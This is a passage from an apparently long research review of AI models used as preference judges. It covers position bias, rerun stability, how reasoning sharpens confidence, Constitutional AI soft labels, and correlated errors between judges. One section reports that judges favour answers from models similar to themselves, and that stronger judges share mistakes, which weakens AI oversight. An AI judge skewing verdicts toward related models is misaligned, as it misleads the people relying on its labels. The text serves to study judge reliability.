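The study is better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. It has only 30 scenarios, GPT-5.1 effectively had two settings, and Claude's reasoning stayed short, with no average above about 800 tokens. Noise in the ten answers also adds to the measured distance between versions, so a smaller distance could reflect a weaker bias, steadier reruns, or both.

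A one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced the arbitrary number's influence more than any increase in reasoning did. Kraishan found this reduction in all five scenarios that tested the instruction, though five are too few for statistical significance. Directing the model's attention also worked better than more reasoning in SAGE, where fixed criteria helped gpt-oss-120b more than a higher reasoning setting did.

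Prompted reasoning can also strengthen position bias when there is no correct answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had four small models make choices that reveal economic preferences such as risk aversion, with and without explaining their reasoning first. When they explained first, the estimated position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3 8B, it changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14.

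Explaining also made the models' choices more deterministic in general, so some of the increase in position bias could come from lower noise. In the toy model, lower noise makes an unchanged position bias look stronger. But it can't explain why Qwen3 8B changed direction.

In contrast, Li and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting reduced position bias for most models on multiple-choice questions. They also found that when models answered questions about several documents, reasoning models' performance depended less on where the relevant document appeared. Both tests had correct answers, whereas the economic choices did not. This makes the economic choices more like judging a close pair under a vague principle, although the models were expressing their own preferences rather than applying a written standard.

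### Taking the explanation away

Feng and colleagues directly tested how prompted reasoning affects judges by rerunning SAGE with a prompt that asked for only the verdict, without the usual explanation. The table shows instability scores on the hard set; higher scores mean less steady verdicts.

| Judge | All questions, explanation | All questions, verdict only | Safety, explanation | Safety, verdict only |
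|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.250 | 0.244 | 0.268 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.269 | 0.266 | 0.228 | 0.233 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.331 | 0.350 | 0.268 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.388 | 0.386 | 0.346 | 0.390 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.396 | 0.413 | 0.398 | 0.408 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.413 | 0.649 | 0.379 | 0.785 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.415 | 0.550 | 0.336 | 0.318 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.436 | 0.447 | 0.286 | 0.352 |
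| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.460 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.382 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.464 | 0.559 | 0.352 | 0.539 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.467 | 0.349 | 0.403 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.502 | 0.417 | 0.353 | 0.358 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.573 | 0.625 | 0.581 | 0.789 |

On the easy set, ten of the 13 judges became less steady when they didn't explain their verdicts. On the hard set, seven became less steady and six became steadier, three of them only slightly. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need to explain themselves on hard pairs, while top models do about as well or better without explanations.

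The scores support only part of this. Qwen3 30B, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku became much less steady. But the two judges that improved most, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o-mini, had been among the three least steady when they gave explanations, and Qwen3 4B, one of the smallest, barely changed. DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini also improved on the easy set, so the effect may depend on something particular to these models rather than on their strength or on close pairs.

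Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 held up because they are reasoning models, which think before they answer even when the prompt forbids an explanation. Their results are therefore little evidence of how a strong judge would do without reasoning.

This experiment may also explain Qwen3 30B's odd baseline score in the test of debating judges. Both Qwen3 judges' baseline scores in that test exactly match their verdict-only scores on both sets, so those judges probably gave no explanations.

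On the hard maths questions, where explanations might be expected to help most, nine of the 13 judges were steadier without them. DeepSeek V3's instability fell from 0.490 with explanations to 0.277 without. One possible reason is that six answers from the same model often reach the same solution, which makes a tie reasonable. A judge that declares a tie in both orders counts as perfectly steady, but one that has to write an explanation may name a winner based on some minor difference, then find another difference when the order changes. Comparing how often judges declared ties under each prompt would test this.

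On the hard safety questions, nine of the 13 judges were less steady without explanations, and Qwen3 30B's instability doubled to 0.785. That score, like JudgeLRM 3B's scores, is too high to come from random choices, so Qwen3 30B must often have chosen the answer in the same position in both orders.

### How a vague principle could divide the runs

Longer reasoning might make verdicts less steady when a judge applies a vague principle, because the judge could interpret the principle differently on each run. No published experiment seems to test this hypothesis directly.

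In the earlier wifi example, one reading of the principle "choose the less harmful answer" favours the refusal that warns about legal trouble, and another favours the one that avoids lecturing the user. In a hypothetical case, the first reading gives a margin of 1 for the refusal with the warning, the second gives a margin of 0.6 against it, and the judge has no position bias.

A judge that answers quickly might blend the two readings. If it gives them weights of 60% and 40%, its margin is 0.36 in favour of the warning. At a noise level of 0.25, it prefers the warning 81% of the time, and two reruns disagree 31% of the time. A judge that reasons at length might instead adopt the first reading in 60% of its runs and the second in the other 40%, then apply the chosen reading consistently. At the same noise level, it prefers the warning 62% of the time, and reruns disagree 47% of the time. Removing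 the remaining noise would reduce the first judge's disagreement to zero but leave the second judge's at 48%.

Each of the second judge's runs could look careful and confident, but the runs would disagree because they interpreted "harmful" differently early on. More reasoning after that point would not remove the disagreement.

Some related findings make this plausible. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) compared models' answers to matched versions of the same case and found that thinking removed some differences between the answers but created others. As the reasoning went on, it pushed the answer to each version further in the direction it was already drifting. The improvement Feng and colleagues got from fixed criteria also fits this explanation.

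Other evidence suggests that a model doesn't always keep its first reading throughout a run. A LessWrong post, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, describes an experiment that interrupted models as they reasoned about a criminal indictment and forced an immediate verdict of innocent or guilty. Late in their reasoning, the models often switched the verdict they leaned toward. A judge that keeps reconsidering might eventually weigh both readings in every run, in which case a larger reasoning budget would make it steadier. That would match the small benefit from reasoning budgets that Hägele and colleagues found on science questions.

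A direct test would be to run a judge many times on the same close pairs, at several reasoning budgets, record which interpretation of the principle each run uses, and then repeat the runs with one interpretation written into the prompt. If the hypothesis is right, runs that use the same interpretation should mostly agree, and specifying the interpretation should remove much of the disagreement. If reruns still disagree as often as before, the instability must have another cause.

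## What does reasoning do to a judge's uncertainty?

A judge that interprets the principle differently from run to run can still end every run nearly certain. Suppose it has to compare the two wifi refusals and answer immediately, and it gives the one with the legal warning a probability of 0.70 and the other 0.30. Software can read these probabilities directly, and they show that the judge rates the pair as fairly close.

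If the judge reasons first, it writes a chain of thought and then gives a verdict that depends on it. In one chain, the judge might start from the user's risk of prosecution, reason that a warning protects the user, and conclude that the refusal with the warning is less harmful. It will then name that refusal with a probability of perhaps 0.98. But this probability is conditional on that one argument, so it leaves out the chance that the judge would have argued something else.

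Suppose 70% of reasoning chains favour the warning, 30% favour the shorter refusal, and each chain ends with 98% certainty in its own conclusion. The judge's overall chance of choosing the warning is then 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.69, almost the same as without reasoning. Two runs would disagree about 43% of the time, but the final probabilities from either run imply only 4%, because most of the uncertainty is now in which argument the judge writes.

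If every chain had favoured the warning, the final probability would also have been 0.98, and reruns would nearly always agree. A single chain isn't enough to tell these cases apart. The toy model treated sharpening as a fall in noise, which fits only the case where the chains agree. Setting the temperature to zero makes the cases even harder to tell apart, because the judge then writes nearly the same chain every time and repeats its verdict, even if 30% of its other possible chains would have reached the opposite verdict.

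### The limits in Constitutional AI

In Bai and colleagues' labeling, the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated without step-by-step reasoning, meaning that verdicts with a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. When they added reasoning, the probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. They attribute this to the chain of thought, which typically contains the verdict before the software reads the probabilities.

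Bai and colleagues note that getting proper soft labels would have required several chains of thought for each comparison. Instead, they limited the labels to between 40% and 60%, so a probability of 99% became 60% and a probability of 1% became 40%. Limits of 20% and 80% had improved the results slightly, and the tighter limits improved them further. Without limits, the trained assistant learned to give more extreme responses. They describe these improvements as qualitative and publish no measurements comparing the limits.

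The limits reduce the influence of each verdict. A standard preference model learns to score two responses so that the gap between their scores matches the log-odds of the label, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two responses' probabilities of being preferred. The gap is 4.6 for a label of 0.99 and only 0.4 for a label of 0.60. A mistaken verdict therefore does much less damage, but the model also learns less from a correct verdict on a clear pair.

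Even with the limits, a clear pair and a close one both get 0.60 if the judge's reasoning ends in certainty, so a single label can't be used to tell them apart. The preference model may recover some of this information from many similar pairs. If 70% of the labels on pairs like the wifi refusals favour the warning, the average label is 0.54, compared with 0.60 where all the labels agree. This works only if the judge's arguments vary. If the judge interprets "harmful" the same way every time, the preference model will learn that interpretation as if it were the only one the principle allowed.

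### What a short explanation does to the spread

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how much an explanation narrows a judge's probability distribution. They tested GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. The judges scored one response at a time from 1 to 9, scored two responses together, or picked the better of two.

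The table shows the average standard deviation of the verdict probabilities for the two judges with published figures. The standard deviation ranges from 0, when the judge is certain, to 0.5, when it splits its probability evenly between the two extremes.

| Judge and task | RewardBench, explanation | RewardBench, verdict only | MT-Bench, explanation | MT-Bench, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
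| GPT-4o, scoring one response | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.041 | 0.116 |
| GPT-4o, scoring two together | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.064 |
| GPT-4o, picking the better | 0.002 | 0.065 | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scoring one response | 0.060 | 0.101 | 0.068 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scoring two together | 0.054 | 0.106 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, picking the better | 0.215 | 0.318 | 0.186 | 0.331 |

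In every case, the spread was smaller with an explanation. The effect was most extreme when GPT-4o picked the better response, the task most like preference judging. On RewardBench its spread fell to 0.002, so it was almost certain on nearly every pair. Llama remained much less certain on the same task.

Greater certainty didn't reliably come with more accurate scores. When scores were calculated as the probability-weighted average of the possible scores, judges were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. These comparisons overlap heavily, since they come from four models, two scoring tasks and five sets of questions. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy in smaller models to sharpening, in which the judge follows one line of argument and its score no longer reflects its initial uncertainty.

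All three small judges were more accurate at picking the better of two responses when they gave an explanation, on both benchmarks. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench, for example, was 74.2% with an explanation and 68.6% without. GPT-4o was the exception on RewardBench, scoring 88.6% with an explanation and 90.5% without. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts is difficult for a small judge, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the information lost to sharpening.

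On MT-Bench, GPT-4o became both more accurate and more overconfident when it explained its choices. On pairs where human raters agreed unanimously, its accuracy rose from 85.9% to 87.3%. Across all pairs, including those where raters disagreed, the squared error between its probabilities and the human votes rose from 0.101 to 0.136. A judge that is nearly always certain has a high error on this measure when people are split.

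Wang and colleagues then compared each judge's probabilities for the same pair in both orders. When GPT-4o picked the better response on RewardBench, the average gap between orders was about the same with an explanation (0.086) as without (0.087). But the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight, was higher with an explanation (0.083) than without (0.037).

When GPT-4o gave an explanation, the average gap and the average squared gap were almost equal, which is possible only if nearly all the gaps were close to 0 or 1. It must therefore have reversed its verdict almost completely on about 8% of pairs and barely changed it on the rest. It was almost certain of its verdict in either order, so its certainty did not predict whether it would keep that verdict after a swap. Without an explanation, its gaps were more moderate.

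The two judges, five answer formats and two benchmarks give 20 such comparisons. With an explanation, the squared gap was larger in all 20 and the average gap was larger in 13. These figures don't show whether explanations made more verdicts flip, because a verdict flips only when the probability crosses 0.5. A change from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the verdict, but a much larger change from 0.95 to 0.55 does not.

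These results all come from short, prompted explanations by models without reasoning training. The researchers tried one prompt per task and generated one explanation per verdict, always taking the most probable next word. A reasoning-trained judge might weigh both sides before committing and so reverse itself less often. But it usually reaches a conclusion before giving its verdict, so its final probability could be just as extreme.

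### Stronger position bias or less noise?

Prompted reasoning changed the position bias of all four small models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, but part of the change comes from measuring the bias in log-odds. Log-odds grow whenever a model's choices become more deterministic, even if position matters no more than before relative to the content of the options.

The models chose between investment portfolios, and the study also estimated how much one extra percentage point of expected return changed the log-odds of choosing a portfolio, holding measured risk fixed. Dividing the position bias by this number gives the extra return, in percentage points, that the option in the other position would need to cancel the bias.

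| Model | Log-odds per point of return, no explanation | Log-odds per point of return, explanation | Position bias in points of return, no explanation | Position bias in points of return, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.182 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.237 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.260 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.311 | 0.608 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

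Llama's position bias rose fifteenfold in log-odds but only about threefold in points of return, so more deterministic choices explain much of the increase. They also explain more than half of Ministral's increase, which was fourfold in log-odds but only 1.6-fold in points of return. They explain almost none of Gemma's increase, because its choices became barely more deterministic while the effect of position relative to return nearly tripled.

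Llama's average bias of 14.4 points is nearly as large as the whole range of returns on offer, which ran from 2% to 18%. This average may overstate the bias on a typical pair. If Llama's explanations produced complete reversals, as GPT-4o's did, a minority of pairs with very large log-odds could account for much of it.

The reversal in Qwen3 8B is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's preference for a position was never very settled. Even without explanations, it favoured the first option on the main set of pairs (by 0.30 in log-odds) and the second option on randomly drawn pairs (by 0.99 on average over ten draws). Reasoning did, however, reverse this preference on the same set of pairs.

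Reasoning also changed the models' risk preferences, so it did more than remove noise from fixed ones. When they explained their choices, Llama and Ministral became less risk-averse, while Gemma and Qwen3 became more risk-averse.

In a separate test in the study, position bias mattered most when the options were closely matched. Seven open models chose between pairs of portfolios without explanations, seeing each pair in both orders. When one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, position never decided the choice in 1,260 comparisons. It decided 14% of choices when the higher return came with higher risk, and 42% when the two portfolios were about equally attractive by the study's formula.

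The toy model predicts this pattern, since position decides a verdict only when it outweighs the margin. The study doesn't repeat the test with explanations. If reasoning makes position matter more relative to content, as it apparently did for Llama, Ministral and Gemma, position will decide more of the close pairs but may still decide none of the clear ones.

### Confident in either direction

Reasoning can also make a model confident in opposite answers to nearly identical questions. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* tested three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models with thinking on and off. The models predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, would commit another crime or would default on a credit card. Each description came in two versions that differed only in the person's sex or race, so a model that ignored this detail would give the same answer to both.

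Across 41,404 usable pairs, thinking created 3,508 disagreements between the two versions and resolved 620. The average gap between the two probabilities of "yes" rose from 0.024 to 0.835 where thinking created a disagreement, and fell from 0.143 to 0.022 where it resolved one.

The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at ten points and forced an immediate answer. In pairs that ended in disagreement, the gap between the two versions grew as the reasoning went on. Usually the model kept its original answer for one version and drifted to the opposite answer for the other. The researchers conclude that thinking mainly strengthens confidence in whichever answer the evidence in the chain favors.

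Thinking created more disagreements than it resolved, largely because there were so few to resolve, as the paper acknowledges. Only 688 pairs disagreed without thinking, and thinking resolved 90% of them. It also introduced disagreement in about 9% of the more than 40,000 pairs that had agreed, so the overall disagreement rate rose from 1.7% to 8.6%.

Sharpening alone can't create these new disagreements. If a model leans towards "no" on both versions, less noise will only make "no" more likely on both. The reasoning must also have moved some answers across the midpoint, and about 29% of individual "no" answers did become "yes". A chain of reasoning that changes the model's answer and then raises its confidence in the new one can reduce consistency more than a chain that only strengthens its initial leaning.

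A smaller replication used prompted reasoning in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. Reasoning again created more disagreements than it resolved, but Llama was less confident in the ones it created, with average gaps of just under 0.3 on the crime and credit questions. So strong confidence on both sides is common but not universal. The models in these experiments also made predictions about people rather than choosing between responses. The experiments are closer to a test of how a judge reacts to an irrelevant change in wording than to an order swap.

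### Steady on clear pairs, divided on close ones

On a clear pair, most chains are likely to reach the same verdict whichever response comes first. Reasoning then removes stray verdicts, so the judge becomes more consistent across both reruns and order swaps. On a close pair, a minor factor, such as which response the judge discusses first, may decide which argument it starts to build. The rest of the chain supports that argument, and the judge ends up certain. If the order of the responses nudges the judge the same way on every run, reruns will agree with each other but swapping the order will reverse the verdict, as happened with the quieter judge on the toy model's close pair.

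The SAGE results of Feng and colleagues give this account some support, because explanations steadied the verdicts of more judges on the easy set than on the hard one. Differences between the judges could also explain this.

Two refusals can be close because they are equally harmful under a single reading of the principle. A vague principle adds another kind of close pair, in which each refusal is clearly better under a different reading. If the judge may declare a tie, its probabilities can distinguish the two kinds. It should put most of its probability on a tie when it rates the refusals as equal. When it is uncertain which reading applies, it should put substantial probability on each refusal and little on the tie, which gives the distribution two peaks.

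Wang and colleagues measured these extra peaks by how much probability must be added to leave a single peak, as a share of the new total. GPT-4o rarely showed extra peaks even without an explanation, and explaining its choice removed almost all of them. When it could pick either response or a tie, its average fell from 0.018 without an explanation to 0.000 with one on RewardBench, and from 0.019 to 0.000 on MT-Bench. Llama's average fell from 0.091 to 0.044 on RewardBench and from 0.081 to 0.051 on MT-Bench.

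Explanations also lowered the correlation between GPT-4o's uncertainty and disagreement among people, from 0.27 to 0.19 on 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several human ratings each. This is a rank correlation, so it would not have changed if explaining had reduced the uncertainty on every pair but kept the pairs in the same order. The drop suggests that explaining also changed which pairs GPT-4o was more uncertain about, though both correlations are weak. When Llama chose between responses, its uncertainty had no detectable correlation with human disagreement, with or without an explanation.

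None of these experiments tested judges on a deliberately vague principle, so the evidence that reasoning hides a split between two readings is indirect. A developer could look for such splits by sampling several chains for the same pair in each order. In the wifi example, ten chains might produce seven verdicts for the warning and three against, and the three dissenting chains would probably show how the judge interpreted "harmful" in those cases.

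Even this would miss some ambiguity. If half of reasonable people find a legal warning preachy but the judge always treats it as useful, all ten reasoning chains will agree. Sampling more chains shows only how often the judge changes its interpretation.

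## Are steadier judges more accurate?

Steadier judges tend to be more accurate, at least on questions with correct answers. But a judge that always treats a legal warning as useful will be steady on the two wifi refusals even if the warning doesn't make a refusal less harmful.

Feng and colleagues found that the steadier of SAGE's 13 judges tended to be more accurate. The RewardBench 2 benchmark supplies correct preference labels for 599 of SAGE's questions. Judges that contradicted themselves more after order swaps also made more errors against these labels, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.88 for SAGE's other score, the number of verdicts that would have to change to fit a single ranking. Both scores also correlated at about 0.80 with errors on the adversarial part of LLMBar, which pairs a correct response with a wrong one written to look appealing.

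Part of this follows from logic. If the correct verdicts fit a single ranking, correcting all of a judge's errors would remove every contradiction. The judge must therefore have made at least as many errors as the smallest number of changes that would make its verdicts consistent. On the hard set, that number averages 4.1 out of 30 verdicts per question for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, so at least about 14% of Gemini's verdicts and 30% of Llama's must be wrong.

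Most of those changes come from order swaps. Every pair with conflicting verdicts requires at least one change, and these required changes account for about 3.8 of Gemini's 4.1 and 8.6 of Llama's 8.9. SAGE's two scores measure nearly the same thing, so the second correlation adds little to the first.

Consistent verdicts don't show that a judge is accurate. A judge that always picked the worse answer would never contradict itself, because its verdicts would fit the reverse of the correct ranking. The minimum number of errors inferred from its contradictions would be zero, even though every verdict would be wrong.

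The correlations are also across different models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a more capable model may be both steadier and more accurate. Making a single judge steadier doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. For example, setting its temperature to zero makes its verdicts more consistent without improving its ability to assess the responses.

### Steady verdicts that are wrong

The link with accuracy also depends on the kind of steadiness. Norman and colleagues published flip rates and rerun stability for 17 judges, along with each judge's kappa, which here measures agreement with the benchmark's labels beyond chance. Ranking the judges on each measure gives these correlations with kappa:

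| Measure of steadiness | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer flips after an order swap | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Higher rerun stability | 0.02 | 0.37 |

Judges that flip less often are clearly more accurate on both benchmarks. Rerun stability is almost unrelated to accuracy on MT-Bench, and with only 17 judges, the JudgeBench figure could be due to chance.

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two repeatable but position-biased judges, show why. Qwen had the highest rerun stability of the 17 judges on MT-Bench, at 0.992, but its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.289. Flash had a rerun stability of 0.988 and a middling JudgeBench kappa of 0.578. Position bias can itself make reruns agree, as in the toy model, though Norman and colleagues call the combination of high rerun stability and strong position bias the "consistency–bias paradox".

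A verdict that stays the same when the answers are swapped can still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B disagreed with the correct label on 35.5% of JudgeBench pairs and flipped its verdict on 36.7%. Each flipped pair has one right and one wrong verdict, so flips account for about 18 points of the errors. The other 17 points must come from pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders, which means roughly 27% of its steady verdicts are wrong. The same calculation gives 28% for Llama 3.3 70B and only a few percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are rough because the accuracy and flip rates come from separate runs.

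A judge can also give steady pairwise verdicts that don't match its own scores. Feng and colleagues had judges score each answer separately, then checked whether the scores implied the same preferences as the pairwise verdicts. On safety questions in the easy set, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts after an order swap on only 10% of pairs, but its scores and pairwise verdicts matched just 34% of the time. Many of the mismatches may be harmless, since two safe answers could get the same score even when one is slightly better.

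Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared two small judges. LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each scored 300 responses three times, from 0 to 100, under the same rubric. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen for 92.3%. But LLaMA's scores correlated less with the average score from nine human raters (0.275 against 0.340) and differed from it by 27.7 points on average, compared with 18.6 for Qwen.

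The difference in correlation could easily be due to chance, so the gap in average error is the better evidence that the steadier judge was less accurate. LLaMA scored responses 23 points too high on average, and repeating the question can't reveal that kind of error. Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain the result either, because their scores correlated with each other at 0.967. However, the test differs considerably from preference judging, because the judges scored single responses, all written by GPT-2, a very small and old model.

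### When judges agree with each other

A developer might use a second judge to catch mistakes that the first makes repeatedly. This measures agreement between judges, which is different from consistency, since two judges can each give the same verdicts every time and still disagree on every pair. They can also agree because they make the same mistake.

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) argues that judges often agree because they respond to the same surface cues, such as formatting and a confident tone. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored 32 models' responses to 100 writing tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual responses correlated at only 0.72.

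The researchers then told the judges to recall relevant knowledge and write a detailed rubric before scoring. Agreement fell from 0.64 to 0.43 on responses from DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 on responses from Qwen3 235B. One response pitched investors on a Chinese tutoring company whose business the government had banned. Gemini and Claude had given it 9.9 and 9.3 out of 10. After recalling the ban, Claude lowered its score to 6.5, while Gemini still gave it 9.9.

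In another comparison, each judge wrote its own rubric from scratch, and agreement averaged about 0.24. Giving the judges the same five headings, such as "style" and "structure", raised it to about 0.62, even though each judge still wrote its own criteria under them. A short written principle might also raise agreement by directing every judge to the same features of a response.

These results show that agreement depends heavily on the rubric, but they are weaker evidence that the original agreement was shallow. Judges with different rubrics partly measure different things, so their scores should diverge even if each rubric is good. Song and colleagues had no human ratings and acknowledge that they can't say which method is more accurate. Their breakdown by subject is also hard to reconcile with the overall falls of 0.14 and 0.22. Agreement rose by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing,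 and the largest fall they describe was 0.06, in literature.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) covers 42 judges. Its most informative part compares five of them with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Standard | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
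| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |

On task quality, which meant meeting requirements that a rater could check, the judges agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% as strong. For hallucinations, the figure was 66%. Mukherjee and colleagues class both acceptability and hallucinations as subjective, which is debatable for hallucinations because someone can often check whether an answer invents facts.

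Averaging the judges' scores narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The researchers estimate that the average of an unlimited number of similar judges would correlate with human ratings of linguistic acceptability at about 0.40, compared with 0.43 for one additional person. That comparison favours the judges, because averaging removes their random errors but not the person's. The remaining gap probably reflects a real difference between the criteria judges and people use.

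In the study, judges also picked the better of two health answers, which is closer to preference judging. Across 2,430 pairs, kappa was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. It isn't clear how much of that gap comes from disagreement among the people, because the dataset combines their labels into a single set.

### Do stronger judges share more mistakes?

If stronger models made fewer mistakes but more similar ones, agreement between them would be less informative than their accuracy suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in multiple-choice answers. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they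 came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They compared the probabilities that two models give to each option, then subtracted the agreement that the models' accuracy alone would produce. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to models of comparable ability from other developers.

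Goel and colleagues asked nine judges whether free-text answers were correct, without showing them the solutions. After controlling for accuracy, all nine tended to give more favourable verdicts to models more similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5 7B, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%.

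These two studies used models that are now old, and neither tested preference verdicts. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested preference verdicts from current models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They measured the correlation between judges' errors, using 400 general pairs from RewardBench and 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

| Judges | Accuracy, general | Error correlation, general | Accuracy, safety | Error correlation, safety |
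|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

On the general pairs, the stronger judges were far more accurate, but their errors overlapped much more. Using judges from different companies didn't reduce the overlap. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) also found substantial overlap in errors across companies when 15 recent models answered questions with checkable answers. The average error correlation was 0.46 between models from different companies and 0.53 between models from the same company.

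On the safety pairs, the stronger judges were barely more accurate than the weaker ones, and their errors were still highly correlated. A majority vote among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 matched the labels on 68% of pairs, slightly below the three judges' average accuracy of 71%.

Wrong labels could explain part of the overlap, and they affect accurate judges most. Suppose two judges each make independent mistakes on 5% of pairs, and 5% of the labels are also wrong. On most of the mislabelled pairs, both judges give the right answer and both get marked wrong. Their measured error correlation is then 0.45, although their real mistakes are unrelated. For two judges that make independent mistakes on 34% of pairs, the same rate of wrong labels gives a correlation of only 0.02.

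Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the error correlation of their small open judges, from 0.208 to 0.226. By the calculation above, this doesn't show that label errors matter as little for the strongest judges. Faulty labels also affect the multiple-choice studies, where two strong models that both reject a wrong answer key will seem to share a mistake. Stronger models probably share some real weaknesses, but these correlations may overstate how many.

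### What accuracy means under a vague principle

A correctly recorded safety label can still reflect an unrepresentative view of what "safer" means. If annotators take it to mean "gives less information" and three judges are scoring by "does more to protect the user", the judges will appear to make the same errors. More accurate labeling wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because it is about what "safer" means.

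Benchmarks often handle such disagreement by treating the majority view as correct. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) did this with a dataset in which 100 people had each labelled how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. When all nine AI judges gave the same answer, it matched the human majority 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong. But when people split 55 to 45, this scoring counts a judge that sides with the 45 as completely wrong.

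Scoring verdicts against the majority label can reward a judge for steadiness alone. Suppose 60% of informed readers think the wifi refusal with the legal warning is less harmful, and 40% prefer the refusal without it. A judge that always picks the warning scores 100%, while one that picks it 60% of the time scores only 60%, even though its verdicts match the split among readers. On pairs like this, a correlation between steadiness and accuracy would partly follow from how the benchmark defines accuracy.

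SAGE's argument about contradictions also runs into trouble here, because it assumes that the correct verdicts fit a single ranking. Majority opinions may not. Suppose three readers rank three refusals as follows:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A judge with perfect accuracy against the majority labels would still give verdicts that SAGE counts as contradictory.

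Judges also differ less in how well they match human preferences than in how well they identify correct answers. Norman and colleagues found that kappa ranged from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, but only from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge's accuracy on one kind of question is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on the other, and neither benchmark tests a vague written principle.

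A developer could make accuracy easier to define by choosing one reading of the principle and asking people to label pairs under it. Agreement with the labels would measure how well a judge applies that reading, but not whether it was the right one to choose. Swapping the order of a pair is informative even without labels, because order shouldn't matter under any reading. But a judge can reach a different, equally defensible verdict after a swap if it applies a different reading, so a changed verdict doesn't prove that either one was a mistake.

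## Do steadier judges follow the principle or their own default?

A judge may give the same verdict every time because it applies the principle well, or because it would give that verdict even without the principle.

If larger judges and judges that reason before answering are steadier, one explanation is that they interpret the principle better, identifying which details of a response bear on harm and weighing them the same way each time. Another is that training gave them firmer preferences, such as about tone or caution, which can affect the verdict when the principle is vague. In the toy model, better interpretation raises r (the push from the principle), and firmer preferences raise d (the default). Swaps and reruns can't distinguish between these two effects.

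The two explanations predict different results when the principle changes. If a judge is steady because it reads well, reversing the principle should reverse its verdict, and removing the principle should greatly reduce its confidence. It should also declare a tie, or say it can't decide, when the principle doesn't settle the matter. A judge that is steady because of its preferences should keep picking the same responses under almost any principle, and name confident winners where the principle supports none. Both explanations could be partly true, since r and d can grow together.

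### Two judges that are both 95% stable

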